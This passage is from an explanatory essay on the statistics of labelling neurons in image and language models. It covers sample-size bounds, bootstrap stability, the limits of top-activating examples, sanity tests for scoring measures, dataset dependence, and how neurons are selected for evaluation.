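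Their simulations also show that adding participants makes the problem worse. With moderate variation among stimuli, 16 participants and 64 stimuli, standardised effects (effects relative to their uncertainty) were 17% smaller in a model that allowed for the variation than in the usual model. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, they were 67% smaller. Extra participants make the estimated response to those particular stimuli more precise, and the usual model wrongly treats this as precision about stimuli in general.

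The same can happen with neurons. Suppose that the team hired 100 people to judge the ten pictures for the dog neuron. Their agreement would settle whether these ten pictures show dogs, but it would add nothing about how the neuron responds to an eleventh. Running the same pictures through the network again wouldn't help either, since a trained classifier normally gives the same activation every time. The team can learn more about how the neuron responds to other images only by testing new ones. Treating the images as fixed would be correct if the team claimed only that the neuron responds strongly to these ten pictures, which is the equivalent of the title about "chair", "house" and "tree".

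### A bound for labels chosen from a list

The calculations so far assume that someone fixed the label before looking at the test images. Automatic labelling methods usually score every candidate concept on the probing dataset and keep the highest-scoring one. If there are 1,000 candidates, a few will score well partly by luck, and the winner is likely to be one of them. Yan and colleagues compare this process to machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human concept that matches a trained neuron rather than a network that matches human labels. In both cases the winner's score tends to be too high on the data used for the search, which let them adapt the theory that bounds this error in training.

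The simplest measure to start with is accuracy. Call the neuron active or inactive on each image, and the concept present or absent. Accuracy is the probability that the two agree on a random image, and the researcher estimates it by the share of *n* probing images on which they agree. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray from the true probability. For any *r*,

P(error ≥ *r*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nr*²).

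Let δ be the risk of being wrong that the researcher accepts, such as 0.05. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *r* gives the margin of error for one concept:

*r* = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

The margin has to hold for every candidate at once, since any of them might win. The next step, known as the union bound, is the one already used for the five neurons: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. With |*C*| candidates, each may therefore have a risk of δ/|*C*|, and the margin becomes

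*r* = √(ln(2|*C*|/δ) / 2*n*), or, solved for the number of images, *n* = ln(2|*C*|/δ) / 2*r*².

For 1,000 concepts, 95% confidence and an error of 0.05, that is ln(40,000) / 0.005, or about 2,120 images.

The number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate concepts. One concept fixed in advance needs 738 images, and 20,000 concepts need about 2,720. Even if the label can be any string of five words from a vocabulary of 20,000, about 10,600 images are enough. The margin of error matters far more, since halving it quadruples the number of images needed.

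Even if every measured score is within *r* of the true accuracy, the concept with the highest score can be up to 2*r* less accurate than the best candidate. Its score may be up to *r* too high, and the best candidate's may be up to *r* too low. With 2,120 images, the chosen concept's accuracy is within 0.10 of the best candidate's. Reducing that limit to 0.05 takes about 8,480 images.

Yan and colleagues state on their project page that the proof requires a finite set of concepts, images drawn independently at random from the population of interest, and a measure between 0 and 1. The team's ten top-activating images were not drawn at random, so the bound does not apply to its study, and adding more top-activating images would not change this.

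### The trouble with rare concepts

Accuracy takes the fewest images to estimate, but it is a poor way to judge a label. If a neuron counts as active only on its top 5% of images, it is inactive on the other 95%, so a concept that never occurs agrees with it 95% of the time. Yan and colleagues' simulations include a fairly good match, in which the neuron is active in 5% of images, the concept is present in 5%, and the two overlap in 3%. The accuracy of that match is 96%, only one point higher than for the concept that never occurs, so an estimate with a five-point margin of error cannot separate the two.

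Recall and precision do separate them, because they ignore the images on which the neuron is silent and the concept is absent. Those images therefore no longer count towards the sample. Precision is accuracy measured only on the concept images, so the *n* in Hoeffding's inequality has to be the number of concept images. Recall uses only the images on which the neuron is active. The Jaccard index divides the number of images in both groups by the number in either, so it uses every image in either group.

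Researchers also use AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it. Its margin of error has ρ(1 − ρ)*n* in place of the *n* used for accuracy, where ρ is now the share of images that contain the concept. AUROC therefore also needs many images if the concept is rare.

The next table applies these formulas to the two cases that Yan and colleagues simulated, with 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and an error of 0.05. The neuron is active on 5% of images in both cases.

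| Measure | Images that count | Random images needed, concept in 5% | Random images needed, concept in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| Recall | Neuron active | 42,400 | 42,400 |
| Jaccard index | Neuron active or concept present | 30,300 | 42,300 |
| Precision | Concept present | 42,400 | 2.1 million |
| AUROC | All, weighted by how rare the concept is | 44,600 | 2.1 million |

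A concept that occurs in 0.1% of images is as common as each class in the ImageNet validation set, where 50 of the 50,000 images show pugs. Bounding recall to within 0.05 requires 2,120 active images, and the set has 2,500. Its 6,000 images of dogs are also enough for the precision of "dogs". For the precision of "pugs", the 50 available images give a margin of 0.33, which is close to useless for a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

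Anyone who works from the paper should take the formulas for these measures from its appendix. The table in the main text defines the quantities in the denominators as fractions of the probing dataset, whereas the bound needs counts. With a fraction of 0.05 in place of a count, the margin for a single concept comes out at about 6. The appendix has the count. (What the paper calls recall is precision here.)

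### How pessimistic the bound is

The figure of 2.1 million images covers the worst case, so fewer will usually be enough. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no measure can have, which occurs at a true value of 0.5. The union bound adds up the risks of error for different concepts as if no two scores were ever wrong at the same time, even though the scores for "dog" and "pug", for example, depend partly on the same images. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the union bound is loose for this reason, and suggest that a bound for a specific set of concepts could be tighter.

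The rare concept in their simulation has a true precision of 0.9. With 50 concept images, the textbook approximation puts the 95% margin of error at about 0.08. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.19 for one concept, and the union bound raises that to 0.33 for 1,000 concepts. Some of the increase accounts for the real risk of picking a concept that scored highest by chance, and the rest is there because the bounds are wider than necessary.

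Yan and colleagues measured the error directly in simulations. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed within. Accuracy had the smallest errors for both concepts. For the common concept, AUROC came second, followed by recall, precision and the Jaccard index, which were close together. For the rare concept, AUROC and precision did much worse than recall and the Jaccard index. This order matches the table, except that for the common concept the bound requires slightly more images for AUROC than for recall, although AUROC had smaller simulated errors. The bounds are evidently loose by different amounts, so when they are close, comparing them is a poor way to choose a measure.

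A second simulation tested how well scoring picks the best concept for a neuron. It scored 1,000 candidate concepts with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%, then compared the true similarity of the top-scoring concept with the highest true similarity among the candidates. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theory predicts.

Yan and colleagues also tried the ImageNet validation set, using the final-layer neurons of a ResNet-50 and the classes those neurons predict. Most measures again improved at about that rate. AUROC improved faster, which they attribute to these neurons having been trained to separate exactly these classes. Neurons in the middle of a network have no assigned class, so AUROC may not improve as quickly for them.

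A researcher can use fewer images to guard against labels that score well by chance if she chooses the label on one set of images and tests it on a fresh random set, as is routine in machine learning. The test then covers only one concept, however many the method considered. Estimating recall to within 0.05 takes 738 fresh activating images by Hoeffding's inequality, or at most 385 by the textbook approximation. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes only 59, provided the label fits all of them.

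To estimate precision for a rare concept, a researcher with a labelled collection can draw the concept images directly from it instead of searching through millions of random pictures. Importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards, can also reduce the number of images needed for other measures.

### Resampling the probing dataset

A bound on a score is not enough to tell whether the label would change with different images. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of probing images for CLIP-Dissect, the labels changed for the "signage" neuron and at least one other, whose label moved between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". They conclude that labels become more accurate with more data. That is plausible, but they support it with only a few examples and do not report how many neurons' labels improved.

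Their main tool is the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample. It has three steps:

1. Draw a new dataset from the probing dataset, of the same size, putting each image back after drawing it. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the label.
3. Repeat this *K* times and count how often each label wins.

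The share of runs that produce a given label measures that label's stability. Yan and colleagues build a set of plausible labels for the neuron, starting with the most frequent and adding the next most frequent until the set accounts for a chosen number of runs, such as 95 out of 100. This takes only modest extra computation, because the network has to process each image only once. In their timing test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time, though the increase was much larger with a list of 20,000 candidate words.

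On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave a neuron its most frequent label in 66.9% of runs on average, compared with the 79.2% mentioned earlier for Network Dissection. Covering 90% of runs took an average of 2.08 labels per neuron for Network Dissection and 3.11 for CLIP-Dissect. So even with a full-sized probing dataset, reporting a single label typically leaves out one or two others that the same method assigns in other runs.

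The comparison between the methods is harder to interpret. CLIP-Dissect tended to choose abstract words, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection's labels are more stable because it uses the concept's location in the image. Near-synonyms may also contribute. If some runs return "slogan" and others return "signage", the label looks unstable even though a reader would learn much the same from either.

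Yan and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the set contains the right concept, but it needs checking before anyone quotes it, because two exponents are swapped between the version in the main text and the one derived in the appendix. With 100 runs, a set that covers 95 of them, and a 5% chance that any one run picks the wrong concept, the main text's formula guarantees a probability of 44% and the appendix's practically zero.

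Neither seems right. The set can miss the correct concept only if at least 95 of the 100 runs picked something else, which would almost never happen if the runs are independent and the error rate is 5%. The appendix's sum looks like the chance of missing the concept, and the main text's guarantee is far weaker than it could be.

A more serious problem is that the runs are not independent in the way the formula requires, because they all draw on the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, most of the runs can be wrong and their labels will still agree. The formula also assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a known margin, and bootstrapping cannot verify either assumption.

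Yan and colleagues open their paper with the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly represents lung opacity, a sign of pneumonia, but in fact responds to markings that one hospital puts on its films. If every film with lung opacity in the probing dataset came from that hospital, every resample would have the same flaw, and "lung opacity" could win all 100 runs. A bootstrap estimates how much the label would vary across similar samples, but it cannot show how the label would change with images from a different source.

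The team's dog neuron could pass in the same way. If it were active only on the 50 pug photographs in the validation set, and the list of candidates included "dog" but no breeds, "dog" would win almost every run, even though its precision would be only 50 in 6,000, or 0.8%.

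## Which images were used

The team chose the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly, but the calculations so far treated them as a random draw from the 2,500 that activate it. This matters more than the small number of images. The top ten can all fit a label that is wrong for most of the neuron's activation range. The team also can't tell from these images how many others fit the label without activating the neuron.

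### How a false label passes

Suppose the team's "dogs" neuron really responds to wrinkled surfaces. Pugs and other wrinkled dogs activate it most, while crumpled cloth, walnuts and elephant skin activate it less. The counts below are invented, but their totals match the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images, including 6,000 of dogs.

| Activation | Images | Dogs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
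| Ten highest | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rest of the top 1% | 490 | 290 | 200 |
| Rest of the top 5% | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Below the top 5% | 47,500 | 5,400 | 42,100 |
| All | 50,000 | 6,000 | 44,000 |

"Dogs" fits all ten top images, so recall at that cut-off is 100%. Recall falls to 60% (300 of 500) over the top 1% of images and to 24% (600 of 2,500) over the top 5%. Precision, with the top 5% counted as active, is 10% (600 of 6,000). The label has some basis, because a neuron unrelated to dogs would have a recall of about 12%, the share of all images that fit the label, but it describes the neuron's behaviour poorly.

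Checking twenty more images would probably reveal the error. Only two or three of ten images drawn at random from the top 5% would show dogs, and about one of ten random dog photographs would activate the neuron.

Vision researchers have long judged neurons by the images that activate them most strongly. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that a network trained only to recognise scenes had also learned to detect objects. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the evidence came from crowd workers, who judged whether strongly activating images fit a label. Zhou and colleagues called the share of these images that fit "precision", but it is recall in the sense used here.

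A detector has to be active on most images of its object and silent on most others. The wrinkle neuron meets only the second condition. It is silent on 96% of the images without dogs, but this shows little because it is silent on 95% of all images. Testing the first condition requires images of the object that nobody selected for how strongly they activate the neuron. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) re-examined the claim by comparing several selectivity measures, including some calculated over all images, mainly on the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet. Bau and colleagues later tested the airplane neuron by applying one threshold to every ImageNet image, which also comes closer to testing whether a neuron is a detector.

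### What weaker activations contain

A defender of top images could argue that weak activations hardly affect the network, so a label can safely leave them out. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are) changed on each validation image. The neuron's effect on an image, *I*ₖ(*x*), is the average of the two changes, each expressed as a fraction of the network's total. They then ordered the images by activation and calculated

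share of effect = Σ |*I*ₖ(*x*)| over the top images / Σ |*I*ₖ(*x*)| over all images.

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would carry 10% of the effect.

| Highest-activating images | Share of images | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 0.319% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 2.007% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% | 13.59% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% | 39.38% |
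| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% | 84.55% |

The cut-off of 15 is the number of images that MILAN, an automatic labelling method, uses to describe a neuron. One version of CLIP-Dissect uses 100. The top 15 images have almost nine times their proportional share of the effect, but there are so few of them that together they account for about a quarter of one percent of it.

Some of the effect at weak activations may be an artefact of setting activations to zero. A neuron whose activation is 0.5 on every image carries no information about the image, but setting it to zero would disturb the later layers every time, and the measure would spread its effect evenly over the dataset. The top images' real share may therefore be larger than 0.258%, but it would have to be about a hundred times larger to reach a quarter of the effect. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average, rather than zero, would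 avoid this problem.

What a neuron responds to can also change as its activation falls. Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based only on its top-activating images, such as "winter sports", would omit the animals. Neuron 140 is more consistent and responds to birds throughout, though to different kinds at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. This description predicts an activation for every image, so a researcher can compare its predictions with the real activations on held-out images.

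La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, studied the range of activations more systematically. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three concepts that best matched the parts of the images that produced those activations. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another matched streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose.

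They then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. About 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, and about 15% responded to related concepts at every activation level. Mu and Andreas, who had looked only at the highest activations, had found unrelated concepts in 31% of neurons. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective and the percentages only indicative.

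Some weak activations seem meaningless. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons received labels such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. The share fell to 37% in the second range and to 1% or less in the upper three. A researcher can therefore probably skip the lowest range and lose little, but looking only at the highest also leaves out the middle, where the labels are specific and often differ from those at the top.

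Even for the highest range, the best combination of concepts covered on average only 22% of the area where the neuron's activation was that high. People may not do much better than software at describing these activations. Oikarinen and Weng cite work by Zimmermann and others in which people could often make sense of a neuron's very highest activations but quickly struggled with a larger part of the range.

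### Two sanity tests for scores

A study can examine the whole range and still accept a bad label if it uses the wrong score. Oikarinen and colleagues check scores by damaging a correct label. They represent the concept as a list of 1s and 0s. The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are twice as many 1s, which imitates one that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds to dogs.

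A reliable score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues require a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests in eight settings with vision and language models. The results below are for the final layer of ViT-B/16, where each neuron's correct concept is known. The layer has one neuron for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the researchers constructed another 400 neurons for broader categories.

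| Score | Neurons whose score fell, missing labels | Neurons whose score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.94% | 0% |
| Precision | 46.09% | 99.62% |
| F1 | 95.64% | 99.70% |
| Jaccard index | 95.34% | 99.62% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 63.08% |
| AUROC | 21.35% | 99.92% |
| Correlation | 99.92% | 99.92% |
| Correlation, half the inputs top-activating | 98.12% | 44.96% |

(AUROC here is the measure defined in the discussion of rare concepts, which the paper calls inverse AUC.)

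The 0% for recall follows from its definition, |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|. Broadening an explanation adds images to *C* and leaves *A* unchanged, so the overlap cannot shrink and recall cannot fall. This is true for any neuron in any network.

Precision has the opposite weakness, because deleting half of *C* at random also removes, on average, half of the overlap, so |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*| rises or falls by chance. Precision fell for a little under half of the neurons. Accuracy again fails on rare concepts, because deleting half of a class's 50 labels changes accuracy by at most 0.0005, less than the 0.001 required.

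F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2|*A* ∩ *C*| / (|*A*| + |*C*|). Suppose a neuron matches its concept perfectly, but missing labels halve recall or extra labels halve precision, while the other stays at 1. F1 then falls from 1 to 0.67 and the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is. Because F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard index, the two scores always rank explanations in the same order, so a paper that reports both has only one piece of evidence.

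Both scores pass on average over the eight settings. The one clear exception was the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where they fell for only 56.77% of neurons when labels were missing. This could happen if the cut-off made the neurons active on far fewer images than contained the concept. |*A*| would then be negligible next to |*C*|, and F1 and the Jaccard index would behave like precision. Even a score that passes should therefore be used with a sensible cut-off.

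For the last block of ResNet-50, the layer in the constructed study, F1 and the Jaccard index fell for every neuron in both tests. This result is slightly less impressive than it sounds because nobody knows the correct concept for a neuron inside the network. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used the concept with the highest Jaccard index, which favours that score. When they added labels, recall again did not fall for any neuron.

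Mistakes in real explanations are not random, so the ViT tests were repeated with each class replaced by the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Recall still never fell, and F1 fell for 99.79% of neurons. With narrower categories, F1 fell for 91.84%. The artificial damage therefore seems to imitate real mistakes fairly well.

The last row of the table shows results for a common compromise, taking half of the images from the top of the range and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. Correlation passes both tests on the full dataset but fails the extra labels test on this sample, because the top images dominate the sample and the result resembles recall. Researchers can still oversample the top images if they reweight the results to correct for it.

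Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Most studies with human raters still measure only recall, to save labour. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* is an exception because its raters judge images from the whole range.

### Choosing inputs by concept

Another way to find an overly broad label is to collect inputs that fit it and see whether they activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, did this for explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Bills and colleagues had produced about 300,000 of these explanations. They scored each one by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, then correlating the predictions with the real activations on ten pieces of text, five that activated the neuron most strongly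 and five chosen at random.

An invented example shows how a false explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top-activating texts all contain "2000", so they fit. The error comes to light only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share *q* of all texts does, the probability of this is

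1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*.

With one text in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. If a researcher instead draws test inputs from the explanation, half will contain "2001", and the measured precision will be about 0.5.

Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 0.6% whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, under the same definitions as here, so on average more than a third of the matching phrases did not activate the neuron and half of the activating passages did not match the explanation. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one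 about Thursday.

GPT-4's scores did not help distinguish better explanations from worse ones. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1. This is partly to be expected, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

Choosing inputs by concept also has a drawback. The precision of 0.64 gives equal weight to each phrase GPT-3.5 listed, however common it is in ordinary text. A neuron that responds to the usual words for a concept but misses the unusual ones would look worse on such a list than on a random sample of text. Both figures are useful, but they measure different things, so a paper should specify which population its precision refers to.

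Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. In one type of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", but with some of its neurons set to the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers ranked neurons by the score of the relevant explanation, then compared swapping the activations of the top-ranked neurons with swapping those of randomly selected ones. On most tasks, the top-ranked neurons did about as well as the random ones. Rankings based on explanations about numbers did better than random selection, but much worse than ranking neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept.

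These experiments measure effects on the model's output, which an explanation of a neuron's inputs isn't meant to describe. But on most of these tasks, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would have worked no better than choosing at random. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer as predicted.

### The choice of dataset

Which inputs activate a neuron most strongly depends on the collection the researcher searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered how much this matters while labelling neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked what a particular song meant. In a collection of Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with a date and reported an event.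 In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Researchers using only one of these collections would have arrived at a consistent and convincing label.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers annotated top-ten lists for randomly selected neurons, mixed with lists of random sentences, without knowing which was which. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the neuron lists and 14% of the random ones. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Annotators also agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the lists from random directions (the neurons combined with random weights), so a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that a BERT neuron is special.

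Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences with similar meanings receive similar activations across the layer, so the ten sentences at the extreme of almost any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents anything. Each corpus also occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier can identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. The extreme sentences in one corpus therefore come from a different region than those in another. The researchers also attribute the effect to annotators seeing patterns too readily.

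Differences in activation level may also contribute. The ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two corpora. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other. Activations that rank highest in one corpus can therefore be mid-range in another, and neurons can respond to different things at different activation levels. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise attribute part of the illusion to using only strongly activating inputs.

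Some patterns held in all four corpora. The researchers sorted each corpus into five bands by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four. That share is small, but chance would produce 1.7% in one corpus and practically none in all four. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several datasets, and this result suggests that some interpretations would pass.

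In vision, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probing datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model, and concluded that the explanations may not generalise beyond the dataset that produced them. Broader findings may depend less on the dataset. La Rosa and colleagues accept that their labels depend on the annotated collection they used, but report that their general results, such as concepts changing with activation level, held with other collections and networks.

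A neuron's label can depend on the dataset used to find it. ImageNet has so many dogs that wrinkled ones can fill the wrinkle neuron's top ten images. In a catalogue of fabrics, the same neuron's top ten would all show crumpled cloth. Each list would be accurate for its own collection, and comparing them would suggest the right label, "wrinkles".

### Neurons that respond to one thing

One could reply that top-activating images work well for neurons that respond to a single concept, and that these neurons are the most worth labelling. Oikarinen and colleagues provide some good evidence for this. They used neurons with known concepts to test whether each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair of neuron and label scored higher than every incorrect pair, and guessing gives a result near 0. For the 1,000 class neurons of ViT-B/16, with the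 1,000 class names as candidate labels, the result was 0.9989 for recall and 0.9998 for correlation, so there was almost nothing to gain from looking beyond the active images.

The result depended on the list of candidates. No class on that list contained another, so an overly broad label was never available. When the researchers added 400 broader categories and matching neurons, recall fell to 0.0832, while correlation fell only to 0.9399. A person who looks at ten pictures and writes down a label also has to choose between narrow and broad labels, because "pugs", "dogs" and "animals" may all fit.

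A neuron that responds only to pugs would pass the team's test under the label "dogs", so we can know that a neuron responds to one kind of thing without knowing how broad that kind is.

It is also hard to know in advance which neurons are specialised. The 15% that La Rosa and colleagues judged consistent were identified by looking at all five ranges. To a researcher who saw only the top of each range, neuron 136, whose images include snow and dog-like animals, would look just as consistent as neuron 140, so top images can't establish the specialisation that the reply assumes.

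Methods such as sparse autoencoders are designed to produce units that each respond to one thing, so the assumption is more reasonable for them. But these units are often active on very few inputs. In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, most scores could detect an overly broad label when the neuron was active on at least 10% of inputs. When activity was rarer, accuracy and several other scores could no longer detect such labels, and recall never could. Checking whether a label is too broad therefore takes more care for a specialised unit.

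Top-activating images are still a sensible way to come up with a label, because they are easy to collect and often suggest an idea nobody would have had otherwise. *Curve Detectors* also used them, then tested the idea on weak activations and drawn curves.

### What the team's 50 images leave untested

The 50 images are the ten that most strongly activate each of the five neurons. For each neuron, another 2,490 validation images are in the top 5% of activations, and nobody has checked whether they fit the label. Averaged over the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, the 15 highest-activating images account for only 0.319% of a neuron's effect, so the top ten account for no more than that. The five neurons could respond to other concepts at moderate activations, as neuron 136 does.

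The team also has no evidence about images that fit a label but don't activate the neuron. At least 5,990 of the 6,000 dog photographs are missing from the "dogs" neuron's top ten. All five labels could be too broad without changing the team's score. The images all come from ImageNet, so the labels may also reflect what is common in that collection.

The team could have tested much more without extra work. If it had drawn each neuron's ten images at random from the top 5%, it would have mistaken the wrinkle neuron for a dog neuron less than once in a million attempts. For "dogs", it could have measured precision from ImageNet's breed labels and the activations it already had, without looking at any new images.

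## Which neurons were shown, and what chance alone would produce

If all five of the team's labels were correct over the neurons' whole range of activations, the team would have explained five of the layer's 2,048 neurons. What a reader can infer about the other 2,043 depends almost entirely on how the team chose those five.

### Five out of five

Call a neuron explainable if the method gives it a correct label, and let *q* be the share of explainable neurons in the layer. If the team had drawn its neurons at random, the chance of five successes would be *q*⁵. The bound used earlier for images with no misses works for neurons too:

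*q*⁵ = 0.05, so *q* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

If five randomly chosen neurons all turn out to be explainable, we can therefore be 95% confident that more than about 55% of the neurons in the layer are. That is just enough to support the claim that most of them are explainable. With four successes out of five, the lower bound would fall to 34%, which is too low to support it.

| Claim about the layer | Random neurons needed, no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
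|---|---|---|---|
| More than half are explainable | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| At least 90% are | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% are | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The team picked its five neurons by hand. Suppose that only 1% of the layer, or about 20 neurons, is explainable. Five random draws would all land on those 20 about once in ten billion attempts, but a team that searches the layer for good examples will find five every time. It would also find five if 90% of the layer were explainable, so finding them doesn't help to decide between the two cases. The five examples show only that at least 0.24% of the layer is explainable.

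A team can pick its examples and still support a claim about the layer if it reports how many neurons it looked at. If it had drawn 20 at random, shown the best five and said that the method failed on the other 15, the lower bound would be about 10%, which is much lower than 55% but a valid estimate for the layer. If the team leaves out the 15 failures, a reader who takes the five for a random sample will get 55%.

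### Drawing neurons from every layer

The team's claim is about "the model's neurons". The outputs of ResNet-50's four blocks have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, for a total of 3,840. In a random sample of 29, about 15 would come from the last block and two from the first. If the method succeeded on all 29, the team could claim that at least 90% of the neurons are explainable, but it would still know very little about the first block. That block holds only 6.7% of the neurons, so the 90% claim could be true even if the method failed on all of them.

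The usual solution is to sample each block separately. With 29 successes from each block, 116 in all, the team could make the 90% claim for any one block. To make the claim for all four at once with 95% confidence, it would need 42 successes from each, because each bound can then have only a 1.25% chance of error.

Equal samples give small layers more than their share of the result, so the team has to correct for this if it wants a figure for the whole network. With *N*ₕ neurons in layer *h*, *N* in total and a success rate of *q*ₕ in the sample from that layer, the estimate is

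*q* = Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × *q*ₕ.

For example, suppose the success rates were 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% from the first block to the last. The plain average, 62.5%, describes the average layer, and the weighted estimate, 76%, describes the average neuron. Both are legitimate.

Even large evaluations often leave out some layers. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which compares methods for describing neurons, tests later-layer neurons of ImageNet models and notes that methods based on Network Dissection might do better on lower layers. The choice of layer could therefore affect the ranking of the methods as well as their success rates.

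### Studies that did not pick their neurons

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) whether larger models and datasets had made single neurons easier to understand. They compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to ConvNeXt. They chose each neuron by drawing a layer at random and then a neuron within it, because drawing at random from all the neurons in a convolutional network would mostly return neurons from the later layers.

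Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. A neuron's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of neurons before the main study. In a pilot with two models, the models' average scores differed by 0.10, and scores within a model had a standard deviation of 0.15. They calculated that they would need 86 neurons per model to detect a difference of that size reliably, and settled on 84 so that the trials would divide evenly among participants. With 84 neurons and that spread, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for each model's average.

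All nine models scored about 80% when the examples were real photographs, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old. If we assume participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 80% means they knew it 60% of the time. A neuron's layer was usually only weakly related to its score. The exceptions were two models trained on 400 million images, where later layers scored higher (rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64).

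These averages come from the easiest version of the task, which used the most and least activating images. When the researchers used less extreme images for two of the models, scores fell sharply, and neurons that scored high on the easy version did not reliably score high on the harder one. So even a team that picked neurons by measured scores instead of by eye might not have picked neurons that people understand well.

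Selection also inflates the scores. If 84 neurons all had a true score of 80% and each received 30 answers, as in this study, the five highest-scoring neurons would average about 93% by luck alone. With new answers, the same five would average about 80%.

Automatic scoring can cover every neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the GPT-4 explanations and scores described earlier to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons (about 0.6%, according to Huang and colleagues) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

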